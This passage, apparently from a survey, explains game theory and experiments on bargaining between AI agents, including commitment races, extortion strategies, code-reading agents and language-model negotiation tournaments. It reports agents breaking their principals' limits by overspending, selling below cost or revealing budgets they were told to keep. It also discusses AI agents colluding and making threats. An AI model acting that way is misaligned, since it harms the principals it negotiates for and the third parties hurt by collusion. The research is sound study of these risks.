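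The theorem has known exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem depends on assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. Fully efficient trade can be possible when people are risk-averse enough or when their wealth affects what they will pay. The theorem remains a standard starting point, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, builds on it for negotiations that cover several things, such as patent portfolios and labour contracts.

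### Agents that must compute what a deal is worth

So far we have assumed that each side knows what a deal is worth to it. In many business negotiations, each side has to work out that value, so test-time compute matters directly. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) warned that an equilibrium between perfectly rational agents generally no longer holds when the agents have limited computing power. They therefore treated each step of computing as a move in the game.

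Their example is two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their trucks. Suppose orders arrive on Friday evening and the trucks leave on Monday morning. Finding the best routes exactly is too hard for large problems, so each company runs a program whose plan improves the longer it runs. At each step, a company can work on one of three problems. Working on its own routes improves its fallback, the plan it will use if talks fail. Working on the joint plan increases the amount the two can share. Working on the other company's routes helps it estimate that company's fallback, and so the lowest offer the other company would accept.

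At the deadline, one company (the proposer) offers the other (the responder) a payment to join its joint plan. If the responder refuses, each company uses its own routes. A deliberation equilibrium is a pair of strategies for what to compute and what to offer or accept, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The responder's best strategy is to compute only on its own routes, whatever the proposer does, because the value of those routes is the least it will accept. The proposer compares what it would keep from the joint plan after paying the responder that minimum with the value of the best plan it could compute for its own routes. If both sides know how fast their programs improve, the proposer puts all its computing into the plan that is worth more to it. If progress is uncertain, it may switch between problems and may use some computing steps on the responder's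 routes.

In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002), Larson and Sandholm let agents make offers and counteroffers after every step. This hardly changed the outcome. The agents compute and make no offers until the first deadline, when one of them makes a single final offer. They wait because an early offer that is too low is refused and reveals something about what the proposer has computed, while one that is accepted was probably too high. The agents may settle early if their programs stop improving their plans before the deadline.

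Suppose companies A and B have a joint plan worth 100, and each has a fallback worth 30. Under Nash's rule, they first take 30 each and then split the remaining 40, so each gets 50. If A uses more computing on its own routes and raises its fallback to 50, only 20 remains to split, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. In Larson and Sandholm's model, the result depends on who makes the final offer, because the proposer offers the other side only its fallback.

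| Fallbacks (A, B) | Nash's rule (A, B) | A makes the final offer (A, B) | B makes the final offer (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 70, 30 | 30, 70 |
| 50, 30 | 60, 40 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

A's better fallback is worth 20 to A when B proposes and nothing when A proposes. When A proposes, it should have put its computing into the joint plan instead. If that had raised the plan's value from 100 to 110, A would have kept all of the extra 10. A proposer's computing can therefore add to the total, but a responder's computing mostly moves money from the proposer to the responder, because the two sides never use the responder's plan when they agree.

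The example also shows why a compute advantage is hard to measure. A's better fallback raises its payoff under Nash's rule from 50 to 60, but A still gets half of the surplus, which has shrunk because A's reservation price rose. Most simulated negotiations write a fixed reservation price into each agent's instructions. They can test whether a stronger agent haggles better, but not how much it gains by computing a better alternative before or during the talks. A firm with a lot of computing power might get better terms mainly by finding better alternatives, and an experiment on surplus shares would miss that gain.

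The model is hard to apply literally to language-model agents. It assumes that each side knows how quickly the other's programs improve, which the two companies might know if they had used similar routing software for years. But a firm rarely knows how much reasoning a rival's agent is doing, or how much that reasoning helps. The model also gives the agents free but limited computing, whereas a firm using a commercial model can usually buy more reasoning. Most seriously, it assumes that agents choose perfectly what to compute. Larson and Sandholm's algorithm for making that choice under uncertainty has a running time that can grow exponentially with the square of the number of steps, and they concede that updating beliefs about the other side may take too much computing for a limited agent.

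Current agents also do the opposite of what is optimal in the model. The model's agents say nothing until the end, while the prompts that Bergemann and colleagues wrote tell agents to open with an aggressive offer and concede gradually. The same line of work matters to those who design market rules, because the option to compute can leave bidders in an auction without a simple best strategy.

### How much larger the stronger machine must be

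A separate branch of game theory studies how much bigger one player's machine must be than the other's to give an advantage. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) models players as finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other side's move determines which state comes next. A machine with more states can remember more and follow more complicated plans, so a difference in size loosely resembles a difference in capability or memory.

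Ben-Porath studied games that two such machines repeat forever and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The smaller side can defend itself by choosing its machine at random. With k states, it can pick a random list of k heads and tails and repeat it. A larger machine can win every round only after it has worked out which of the 2^k possible lists it faces.

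In these games, the larger machine's long-run gain shrinks to zero as both machines grow, even if it has the square or the cube of the smaller one's number of states. Ben-Porath proved that the larger machine gets the full gain when its number of states exceeds roughly exp(c × n × ln n), where n is the smaller machine's number of states and c is a constant. The larger machine then has enough states to identify its opponent and play the best reply to it.

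Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the exact threshold for predicting an opponent in matching pennies. The larger machine needs about 2 to the power k states to predict a machine with k states. That is about 1,000 states against a 10-state machine, but about a thousand trillion against a 50-state machine. When each side has ten possible moves instead of two, the larger machine needs 10 to the power k states. The change near the threshold is gradual, so a machine with 1.999 to the power k states already wins almost every round. Neyman and Spencer left open how much a machine well below the threshold can gain, and did not work out how long the larger machine needs to learn its opponent's pattern. In a short negotiation, that learning time could matter more than the machine's size.

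In bargaining, unlike matching pennies, both sides can gain. Ben-Porath showed that in such two-player games, if the gap in machine size is well below exponential, the possible long-run outcomes are the same as if neither machine had a limit. These outcomes include many different splits, and the theory does not determine which one the players reach. With an exponential gap, the larger side can guarantee itself more and can hold the smaller side to less if cooperation breaks down. This strengthens its threats but does not by itself give it most of the surplus.

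Language models are only loosely comparable to automata, but the comparison gives a useful sense of scale. A model reads a limited amount of text at a time, its context, and each possible context can be treated as a state. Doubling the length of the context squares the number of possible contexts, which by Ben-Porath's standard is too small a gap to bring a lasting advantage. But a language model cannot attach an arbitrary move to each context, as an automaton can to each state, and Ben-Porath's players have unlimited ability to choose their machines. His limits concern how complicated a strategy is to carry out, while much of a capable model's advantage probably lies in finding a good strategy.

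The smaller side's defence also depends on choosing its machine at random and in secret. An agent can randomise easily, and Xianyu's selling agent already draws its counteroffers at random from a range. Keeping the choice secret is harder. If a small seller uses a popular public model with a standard prompt, a rival can buy access to the same model and rehearse thousands of negotiations against it. The rival can then learn which arguments make the model concede and how low it tends to go, without owning an exponentially larger machine.

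## Can the weaker or simpler agent have the advantage?

A buyer who practices against a copy of the seller's agent may find that it never sells the laptop for less than $450, whatever anyone writes to it. If the laptop is worth $500 to him, he should pay $450, because his only alternative is no laptop. Better reasoning does not get him a lower price, and may be why he accepts this one.

This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that a capability gap or extra test-time compute leads to bargaining dominance.

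### Binding oneself to a price

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described bargaining power as the power to bind oneself. He denied that intelligence or skill in debate is always an advantage, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

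The same logic applies in a take-it-or-leave-it game over the laptop's $200 surplus. Suppose the seller's agent is a program a few lines long that accepts only offers giving the seller at least $150 of the surplus. The buyer's agent runs on a capable model, knows this rule and can make one final offer. If the program refuses, both sides get nothing, so the buyer's agent offers $150, leaving the buyer with $50.

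A second capable agent that reasons better than the simple program but cannot bind itself would earn $149 less in the same position. It may have threatened to refuse low offers, but once the final offer arrives, it gains more by taking $1 than by refusing. The buyer's agent foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $199.

The program gains because its rule is fixed and the other side knows it, so a capable model that could bind itself to the same rule would earn just as much. If the other side does not know the rule and expects an even split, it will offer $100, the program will refuse, and both principals will lose a deal that would have suited them.

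An AI agent with fixed instructions resembles another of Schelling's examples, a buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The limit helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and the board cannot be reached. Today's AI agents often meet neither condition. Their instructions are usually hidden, and any agent can claim that its principal has forbidden it to go higher. A principal who approves each purchase on a phone can also raise the limit. An agent that spends without approval under a preset limit can hold firm more easily, if the seller can verify the limit and cannot reach the principal.

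Commitments have much less effect when they might not hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players who try to commit before talks begin, with much uncertainty about whether they will later be bound or free to compromise. As both players' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the weighted version of Nash's rule. This may describe two language-model agents better than Schelling's bet does, since a model told never to go below $450 might still accept less after enough pressure.

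### When both sides race to commit

Schelling noted that if every firm offer were binding and each side knew the other's limit, the first firm offer would win. He then imagined the two sides bargaining by letter, with each letter binding its writer on signing. The letters may cross in the post, leaving both bound to incompatible positions and unable to trade. Two software agents are in the same situation if each sends a binding final offer before the other's arrives.

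*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends this reasoning to AI. It considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and so ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in and, unless it has a reputation to protect, will give in to any threat it believes. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

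Which agent commits first matters less than which one learns about the other's commitment. If the buyer's agent spends an hour simulating the seller's program and discovers that it rejects any offer below $150, the agent will offer $150. If it had instead skipped the simulation and bound itself to offer no more than $100, a seller's agent that was still free to adapt would have had to accept. The extra test-time compute cost the buyer $50 because it revealed a rule that the buyer's agent could only give in to.

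Agents that commit early do so while they know little. If both sides bind themselves to demand $150 of a $200 surplus, they reach no deal. Kokotajlo thinks even agents that try to be fair could make incompatible commitments. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one measures fairness by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which divides gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for.

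In the laptop sale, the two rules give different prices if a contract with the manufacturer forbids the seller to go below $400. Nash's rule still sets the price at $400, so each side gains $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained, which is $200 for the seller and $100 for the buyer. The seller therefore gains twice as much as the buyer, at a price of about $433. A buyer's agent that refuses to pay more than $400 will never reach a deal with a seller's agent that refuses to take less than $433, though each demand is fair under one of the rules.

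Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held, and he is mainly worried about very advanced AI. He accepts that reputation usually prevents this sort of bullying when stakes are low, because a victim who gives in once invites more of it. This makes a commitment race less likely over one laptop than over a large one-off contract. He also argues that AI agents might be more prone than people to these races. For example, software can bind itself by changing its own code, which may also make its threats more credible.

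A reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes first. It can then choose a moderate demand and a penalty that grows with the size of the conflict. In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, or $94 out of $200, instead of nothing.

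The post's author later found a possible flaw in this argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to opponents that had bound themselves to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This would save some deals, but it would also reward agents for making ultimatums without thinking, which would restart the race.

### Extortion in repeated dealings

A simple strategy can also gain an advantage when two agents meet repeatedly. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

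Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can impose an unequal split by cooperating with four fixed probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their example, the extorting player cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only she cooperated, 7/26 after only her opponent did, and 0 after both defected. Over many rounds, her average gain above 1 (the payoff when both defect) is three times his, whatever he does.

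If the opponent always defects, both players score 1. As he cooperates more, his score rises, and the extorting player's score rises three times as fast. His best response is to cooperate every time, which gives him about 1.91 and her about 3.73. An opponent that makes small changes and keeps those that raise his score should therefore move towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against a strategy that made the extorting player's gain above 1 five times his. In every run, she reached her maximum of 3.94 and he ended with 1.59. They did not prove that this must always happen.

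Extra memory does not help the victim. Press and Dyson proved that, against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same scores as some strategy that uses only the last round. A language model therefore cannot escape the three-to-one ratio by studying a thousand past deals.

The opponent who gives way lacks what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind. He improves his own score without considering that the other player might change her strategy in response. A more sophisticated opponent can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which turns the game into a dispute over an ultimatum. But if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing only lowers his own score, so the simpler player again has the advantage because she can't respond.

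A language model does not normally retrain itself during a negotiation, but the firm using it may adjust it over time. Suppose a buyer reviews its agent's settings every month and keeps whichever earned the most. If a supplier follows an extortionate strategy, those reviews will gradually lead the buyer to cooperate on the supplier's terms. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) sets up a related contest between two language models. One learns after every episode and treats its opponent as fixed. The other updates only after observing several of its opponent's updates, so it can be trained to steer that learning.

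The evidence on whether extortion works against people is mixed. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants played against either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortioners outscored every person they played, yet earned less than the generous strategies did, because people refused to cooperate fully. Refusing hurts the extortioner more than the player, since a player who gives up one point takes three from an opponent with a three-to-one strategy. A later experiment, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), found that the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one.

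Extortion also does poorly when it spreads. Two players who each insist on three times the other's gain both end up with a payoff of 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that extortionate strategies do not last in an evolving population and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that generous strategies succeed instead.

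Extortion may work better in markets than these models suggest. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), it does considerably better when the two players come from separate populations. Buyers and sellers are often separate in this way. If only suppliers use extortionate agents, those agents never have to deal with each other.

### How a stronger agent can respond

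A capable agent can also commit, and its principal may be better placed to make the commitment believable. Schelling noted that a union engaged in many negotiations can stake its reputation on each one, while an employer that deals with only one union cannot. Unlike a supplier with a single contract, a retailer whose agents talk to 2,000 suppliers can say that conceding to one would mean conceding to all, provided the suppliers can find out what others were paid. Running more agents could therefore strengthen the larger side's commitments.

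A strong agent can also foresee meeting stubborn programs and announce its own limit before it studies them, or its principal can set a rule for dealing with them in advance. One such rule is never to reward an opponent for binding itself. An agent following this rule refuses the $50 that the stubborn program leaves it, even though it then gets nothing. In the comments on the 2025 reply to Kokotajlo, a reader argues that this refusal punishes whoever sent the program, even though the program itself cannot change.

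Suppose all agents offer a flexible seller an even split of the $200, but some refuse on principle to give a stubborn seller the $150 it demands. If more than a third refuse, the stubborn seller averages less than $100 per negotiation, and whoever it bargains for would do better to replace it. Each refusal costs the principled agent $50. The agent can reduce this cost by accepting the bad deal at random 60% of the time. The stubborn seller then expects $90, still less than an even split, and the principled agent loses an average of only $20.

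The refusing agent bears this cost, while most of the benefit goes to others who later meet fewer stubborn programs. A firm that negotiates thousands of times may recover the cost through later deals, but someone selling one laptop would not and should probably take the $50.

A buyer loses less by walking away when other sellers are available. If another seller offers the same laptop at $400, the buyer gains $100 there and has no reason to accept a $50 gain from the stubborn program. In a market with many similar sellers, a stubborn program therefore mostly loses sales. Commitment helps most when two parties can deal only with each other, such as a manufacturer and the only maker of a part it needs.

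### Agents that can read each other's code

Commitment works only if the other side can see it, and software could in principle show its rules directly. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

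The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 3, because the code no longer matches and CliqueBot defects too. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, each player would do better by defecting, whatever the other did.

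CliqueBot is fragile because two versions of it will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each appears to need the other's decision first.

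Programs can also simulate each other. Two programs that always did this would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs that skip the simulation with a small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. If that probability is 5%, the chain averages 20 runs. Proofs and simulations both use test-time compute, so an agent with a very small budget may be unable to verify that an opponent will cooperate, even when it would.

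Agents that can read each other's code can make reliable promises, but this does not determine who gets more. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce every individually rational outcome. Suppose the laptop's buyer and seller both submit a program that trades at $450 if the other program is identical and otherwise refuses. Neither gains by switching to a different program. The same is true of a program that trades at $310, or at any other price between their limits, so the two sides still have to bargain over which program to use.

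A short rule may have an advantage because anyone can read it and see what it will do, such as refuse offers below $150. Nobody can be sure how a language model will respond to the next message by reading its billions of numbers. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents usually have only partial access to each other, and may be able to query a model without seeing its inner workings. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation. They treat such cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents, so it may be bad for everyone else.

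A capable agent can submit a short, readable program to negotiate in place of its unreadable model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and saw cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies emerge. Deception is possible because readable code may still be hard to understand, which could give the advantage back to the side with the better model.

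### Stubborn agents in a mixed market

How well a stubborn agent does depends on how many other agents are stubborn. Suppose two agents bargain over the $200, and each either insists on $150 or is flexible. Two flexible agents split it evenly. The table shows what one agent earns in each case.

| This agent | Against an agent that insists on $150 | Against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on $150 | $0 | $150 |
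| Flexible | $50 | $100 |

The stubborn agent beats every flexible agent it meets, so principals have a reason to adopt it while it is rare. Once half of all agents are stubborn, both kinds earn an average of $75, and no principal gains by switching. A quarter of negotiations then fail, and everyone earns less on average than the $100 they would earn if all agents were flexible.

In a game like this, each move is the choice of an agent to send. Economists call it a meta-game. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, estimates a meta-game from negotiations between language models. The models divide a set of items that each side values differently, much like Bill and Jack in Nash's example. The researchers treat each model as a strategy that turns a description of the situation into a way of negotiating.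 They estimate the payoffs when these strategies meet, then look for equilibria, meaning choices of model that no principal would want to change alone.

This is a better test of a stubborn agent than a series of separate matches, because it counts the deals that stubborn agents lose when they face each other. It also allows for the possibility that the best model to send depends on which models others send, in which case a ranking by general capability would be a poor guide. But the study does not test Schelling's argument directly, because a model may bargain hard without being bound to do so, and its opponent cannot know in advance that it will hold out.

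Other evidence suggests that narrow programs can out-bargain language models without any commitment. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, leading language models and specialised Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to update their estimates, in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents gained the most surplus by making aggressive offers, many of which the other players rejected. They won by calculating well in a game that suited them, and the language models they beat are now more than a year old. An experiment to isolate the effect of commitment would have to give two sellers' agents the same rule, show the opponent only one agent's rule, and compare the prices.

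## Does the more capable model get the better deal?

In most simulated negotiations between a stronger and a weaker model, the stronger one gets more of the surplus. How much more depends on the role, the game and the opponent, and few models take the larger share both as buyer and as seller.

### Haggling over electronics, cars and homes

One simulation of consumer purchases compared "imbalanced games" with evenly matched ones. One agent plays a shop that knows its wholesale cost, and the other plays a customer with a budget. As a baseline, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, bargained with each other, and the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the list price.

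The researchers then replaced one side with an older or smaller model, either GPT-3.5 or one of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the weaker model was the seller, a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 11% to 17% off. The weaker sellers took in 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 had in the same role, and GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. Weaker buyers lost much less, paying 1% to 2% more than the baseline.

The losses are larger as a share of surplus than as a share of price. If the laptop from the earlier examples would have sold for $400, a seller who gets 9.5% less receives $362, and her gain over her $300 minimum falls from $100 to $62. A buyer who pays 2% more loses only $8 of his $100 gain. Sellers probably lose more than buyers because the list price limits how much a buyer can overpay. A buyer's agent that gets no discount misses only the 6% that a good one would have won, while a seller's agent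 can be talked down to cost or lower.

DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model in all of these comparisons, which cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. They therefore leave out whatever the principals lost when talks failed.

The simulation also recorded how often agents broke their principals' limits. The table gives the rates for six of the nine models.

| Model | As buyer, paid more than its budget | As seller, sold below cost |
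|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The weakest models broke their limits most often, but among the rest, more capable models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, overspent least often, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 overspent more than seven times as often. Sellers had the most trouble with customers who had very small budgets. When the budget was below the shop's cost, the right outcome was no sale, but Qwen2.5-7B still sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of cases.

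Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, often after the seller asked how much they could spend. They had been instructed not to reveal their budget unless strictly necessary, but many answered anyway, and the seller then asked for a price close to the figure they gave. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

A large budget also made buying agents bargain less. They tended to accept the first price within their limit, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. A principal can partly correct for this by giving the agent a limit below the true one, at the risk of losing some deals.

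### A tournament of 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran a larger and more even test in their simulator. Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products, and for the other 200 the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. All agents received the same tactical advice. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus across its five opponents, first for completed sales only and then with failed negotiations counted as zero.

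| Model | Buyer, completed sales | Buyer, failures as zero | Seller, completed sales | Seller, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus overall, so even o3 averaged slightly less than half as a buyer. That average includes its matches against itself, in which the buyer got only 32.3%. Without those matches, and with the other four opponents weighted equally, o3 took about 51% as buyer and 79% as seller. That barely passes the test of dominance set out for the laptop, which requires more than half in both roles.

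Some pairings were much more lopsided. An o3 seller took 88.4% of the surplus from a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer, which would mean a price of $477 for the laptop. An o3 buyer took 61.8% from a DeepSeek-V3 seller, which would mean $376. The choice of models would change the price by about $100 on a laptop with a $200 surplus.

### How o3 got its prices

As a seller, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. For the laptop with a $300 minimum, that would be $912 for o3 and around $600 for the others. o3 then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of the gap between its current price and its minimum in each round. At a constant rate of 55%, its price for the laptop would fall from $912 to $575, $424 and then $356.

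Suppose one buyer would pay up to $600 and another up to $500. The first may accept at $575, because the price has dropped below his limit and he doesn't know a lower one is coming. The second has to refuse, and buys for $424 a round later. The seller has charged each buyer according to what he would pay without learning either limit. Economists call this price discrimination, and Bergemann and colleagues use it to explain why the strongest model could get the highest share and also complete the most sales. Opening high let it find the buyers who would pay a lot, and conceding quickly kept the others from walking away.

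As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly, giving up only 43% of the remaining distance per round. This earned it nearly as large a share as o3, but it closed 91.7% of its possible sales, the lowest rate of any seller.

When the price is falling, a buyer can pay less by waiting. The first buyer in the example could also have had the laptop for $424. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead raised its bid each round by an average of 67% of the distance to its limit, and its negotiations ended soonest. If it opened at $350 with a $500 limit, its next bids would be about $450 and $484, which nearly reveals the limit. At o3's rate of 47%, the next bids would be about $420 and $458. Conceding quickly did not win Flash more deals. It completed 86.4% of its possible purchases, the lowest rate of any buyer, while o3 completed 98%.

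Flash did worst on cheap goods, taking 17% of the surplus, compared with 30% on the most expensive fifth of products. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider gap between the two sides' price limits on expensive items, which leaves more room for mistakes. The best models got a similar share at every price.

For 200 of the products, no price fell within both sides' limits. As a buyer, o3 still got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Neither seller sold at a loss to any of the other buyers. Testing against only those buyers would have missed the problem, so a firm that wants to know whether its agent keeps to its limits has to test it against the hardest bargainer it might meet.

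The tournament does not show which quality of o3 produced these results. o3 is a reasoning model, so it probably also used more test-time compute than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, although Zhang and colleagues found in their own games that longer reasoning did not reliably help. The link between opening high and winning is also only a correlation across five models. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to open at three times its minimum would show how much of o3's lead comes from opening high, which any agent could copy.

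### What the better model costs

For a $200 surplus, switching the buyer's agent from Gemini 2.5 Flash to o3 would raise the buyer's average gain from $42 to about $93, counting failed negotiations as zero. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that o3 read and $8 per million that it wrote. A ten-round negotiation in this simulator can reach about 16,000 tokens, so using o3 would probably cost less than a dollar, even if it reread everything at each turn and wrote a lot of private reasoning.

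At that price the stronger model is worth using to bargain over a laptop, but not always over a bag of ping-pong balls. The other side can also afford it. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when both sides used DeepSeek-V3 and 67.7% when both used o3. If this held in real markets, prices would rise for buyers if everyone moved to stronger agents, even though nobody would have a compute advantage. The seller's edge comes partly from the rules, which let the seller name the first price.

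In early December 2026, Yale University promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported it without naming the models or the winner. This is almost certainly the same tournament, since both counts match and Bergemann and Ghili work at Yale. The word "leading" is out of date, because all five models were on the market by mid-2025.

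### Does a stronger agent enlarge the surplus?

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games in which the agents can create value as well as divide it. The agents divide a set of items in the item allocation game, negotiate a diplomatic treaty in treaty bargaining, and decide together which projects to fund in participatory budgeting.

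To judge whether a stronger agent took too much, the researchers needed a fair division to compare with. In a Princeton thesis of the same title from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues describe using Nash's rule for items and treaties and Lindahl cost sharing for budgeting. Under Lindahl's rule, each agent pays for a shared project in proportion to what it is worth to that agent. If a $90 project is worth $120 to one agent and $60 to the other, the first pays $60 and the second $30. An agent counts as exploiting the other if it regularly does better than these baselines at the other's expense.

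More capable agents increased the total gain and also extracted more from weaker opponents. Whether the weaker side benefits depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two weak agents reach a deal worth $160 out of a possible $200 and take $80 each. One side then switches to a stronger model, and the total rises to $190. If the stronger agent takes $100, the weaker side gets $90 and both are better off. If it takes $120, the weaker side gets $70, which is $10 less than it got against its old opponent.

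Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not always make everyone better off. They place the point where play turns from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. A small gap in capability may therefore help both sides, while a larger one may hurt the weaker side. This also suggests that cheap models were not yet good enough to protect their users from the best ones.

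The degree of competition, meaning how far the agents' interests conflict, also matters. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack gain a lot because Bill wants the pen much more than Jack does. If both wanted the pen and nothing else, skill could not create any value. More competition lowered the agents' combined payoff in all three games. Zhang and colleagues also report that the effect of capability becomes "non-monotone at high competition", meaning that a more capable model sometimes does worse than a less capable one when interests conflict strongly. This finding appears in only one of the two versions of the abstract on the conference website. A more capable agent may press harder and lose more deals when little can be gained from trading, but neither abstract gives a reason.

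The accounts also differ on treaties. According to the thesis, exploitation was strongest in item allocation and treaty bargaining. The later abstracts describe treaty bargaining as more stable than the other two games when agents differ in capability. Both can be true if stronger agents take an unfair share of treaties but that share grows smoothly with the capability gap. The results may also have changed as the researchers ran more games. Budgeting depended more on coordination when money was short, since a clever agent gains nothing from shifting costs to others if the group then fails to fund any project.

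Some games had up to ten agents. Early results in the thesis suggest that a capable agent keeps, and sometimes increases, its advantage in larger groups through coalitions and focal points (obvious solutions that everyone expects the others to choose). An agent that makes the first sensible-looking proposal may get the others to settle on a plan that favours it, without having to out-argue each of them separately.

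### Opening offers and bargaining styles

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) did not find that better reasoning led six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic towards one best way to bargain. Convergence of this kind would shrink the gap between models as they all improved. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, always with a seller's minimum price of 40 and a buyer's maximum of 60. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

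In a second game, one agent proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept, refuse or make a counterproposal. Both get nothing if they run out of turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 out of 100 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. It also did well when it moved first in a game about exchanging resources. Moving first helps any model, so these results show that a strong agent can use a good position, but they don't show it overcoming a bad one.

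Which side earned more depended on the surplus, the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargained with itself, the seller earned more if the surplus was below about 50, and the buyer earned more if it was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65. The sellers' opening prices may explain this. In 100 games with varying limits, both models tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever their costs were. A seller who asks for 50 when the buyer would pay 130 gives up most of the surplus before the bargaining starts.

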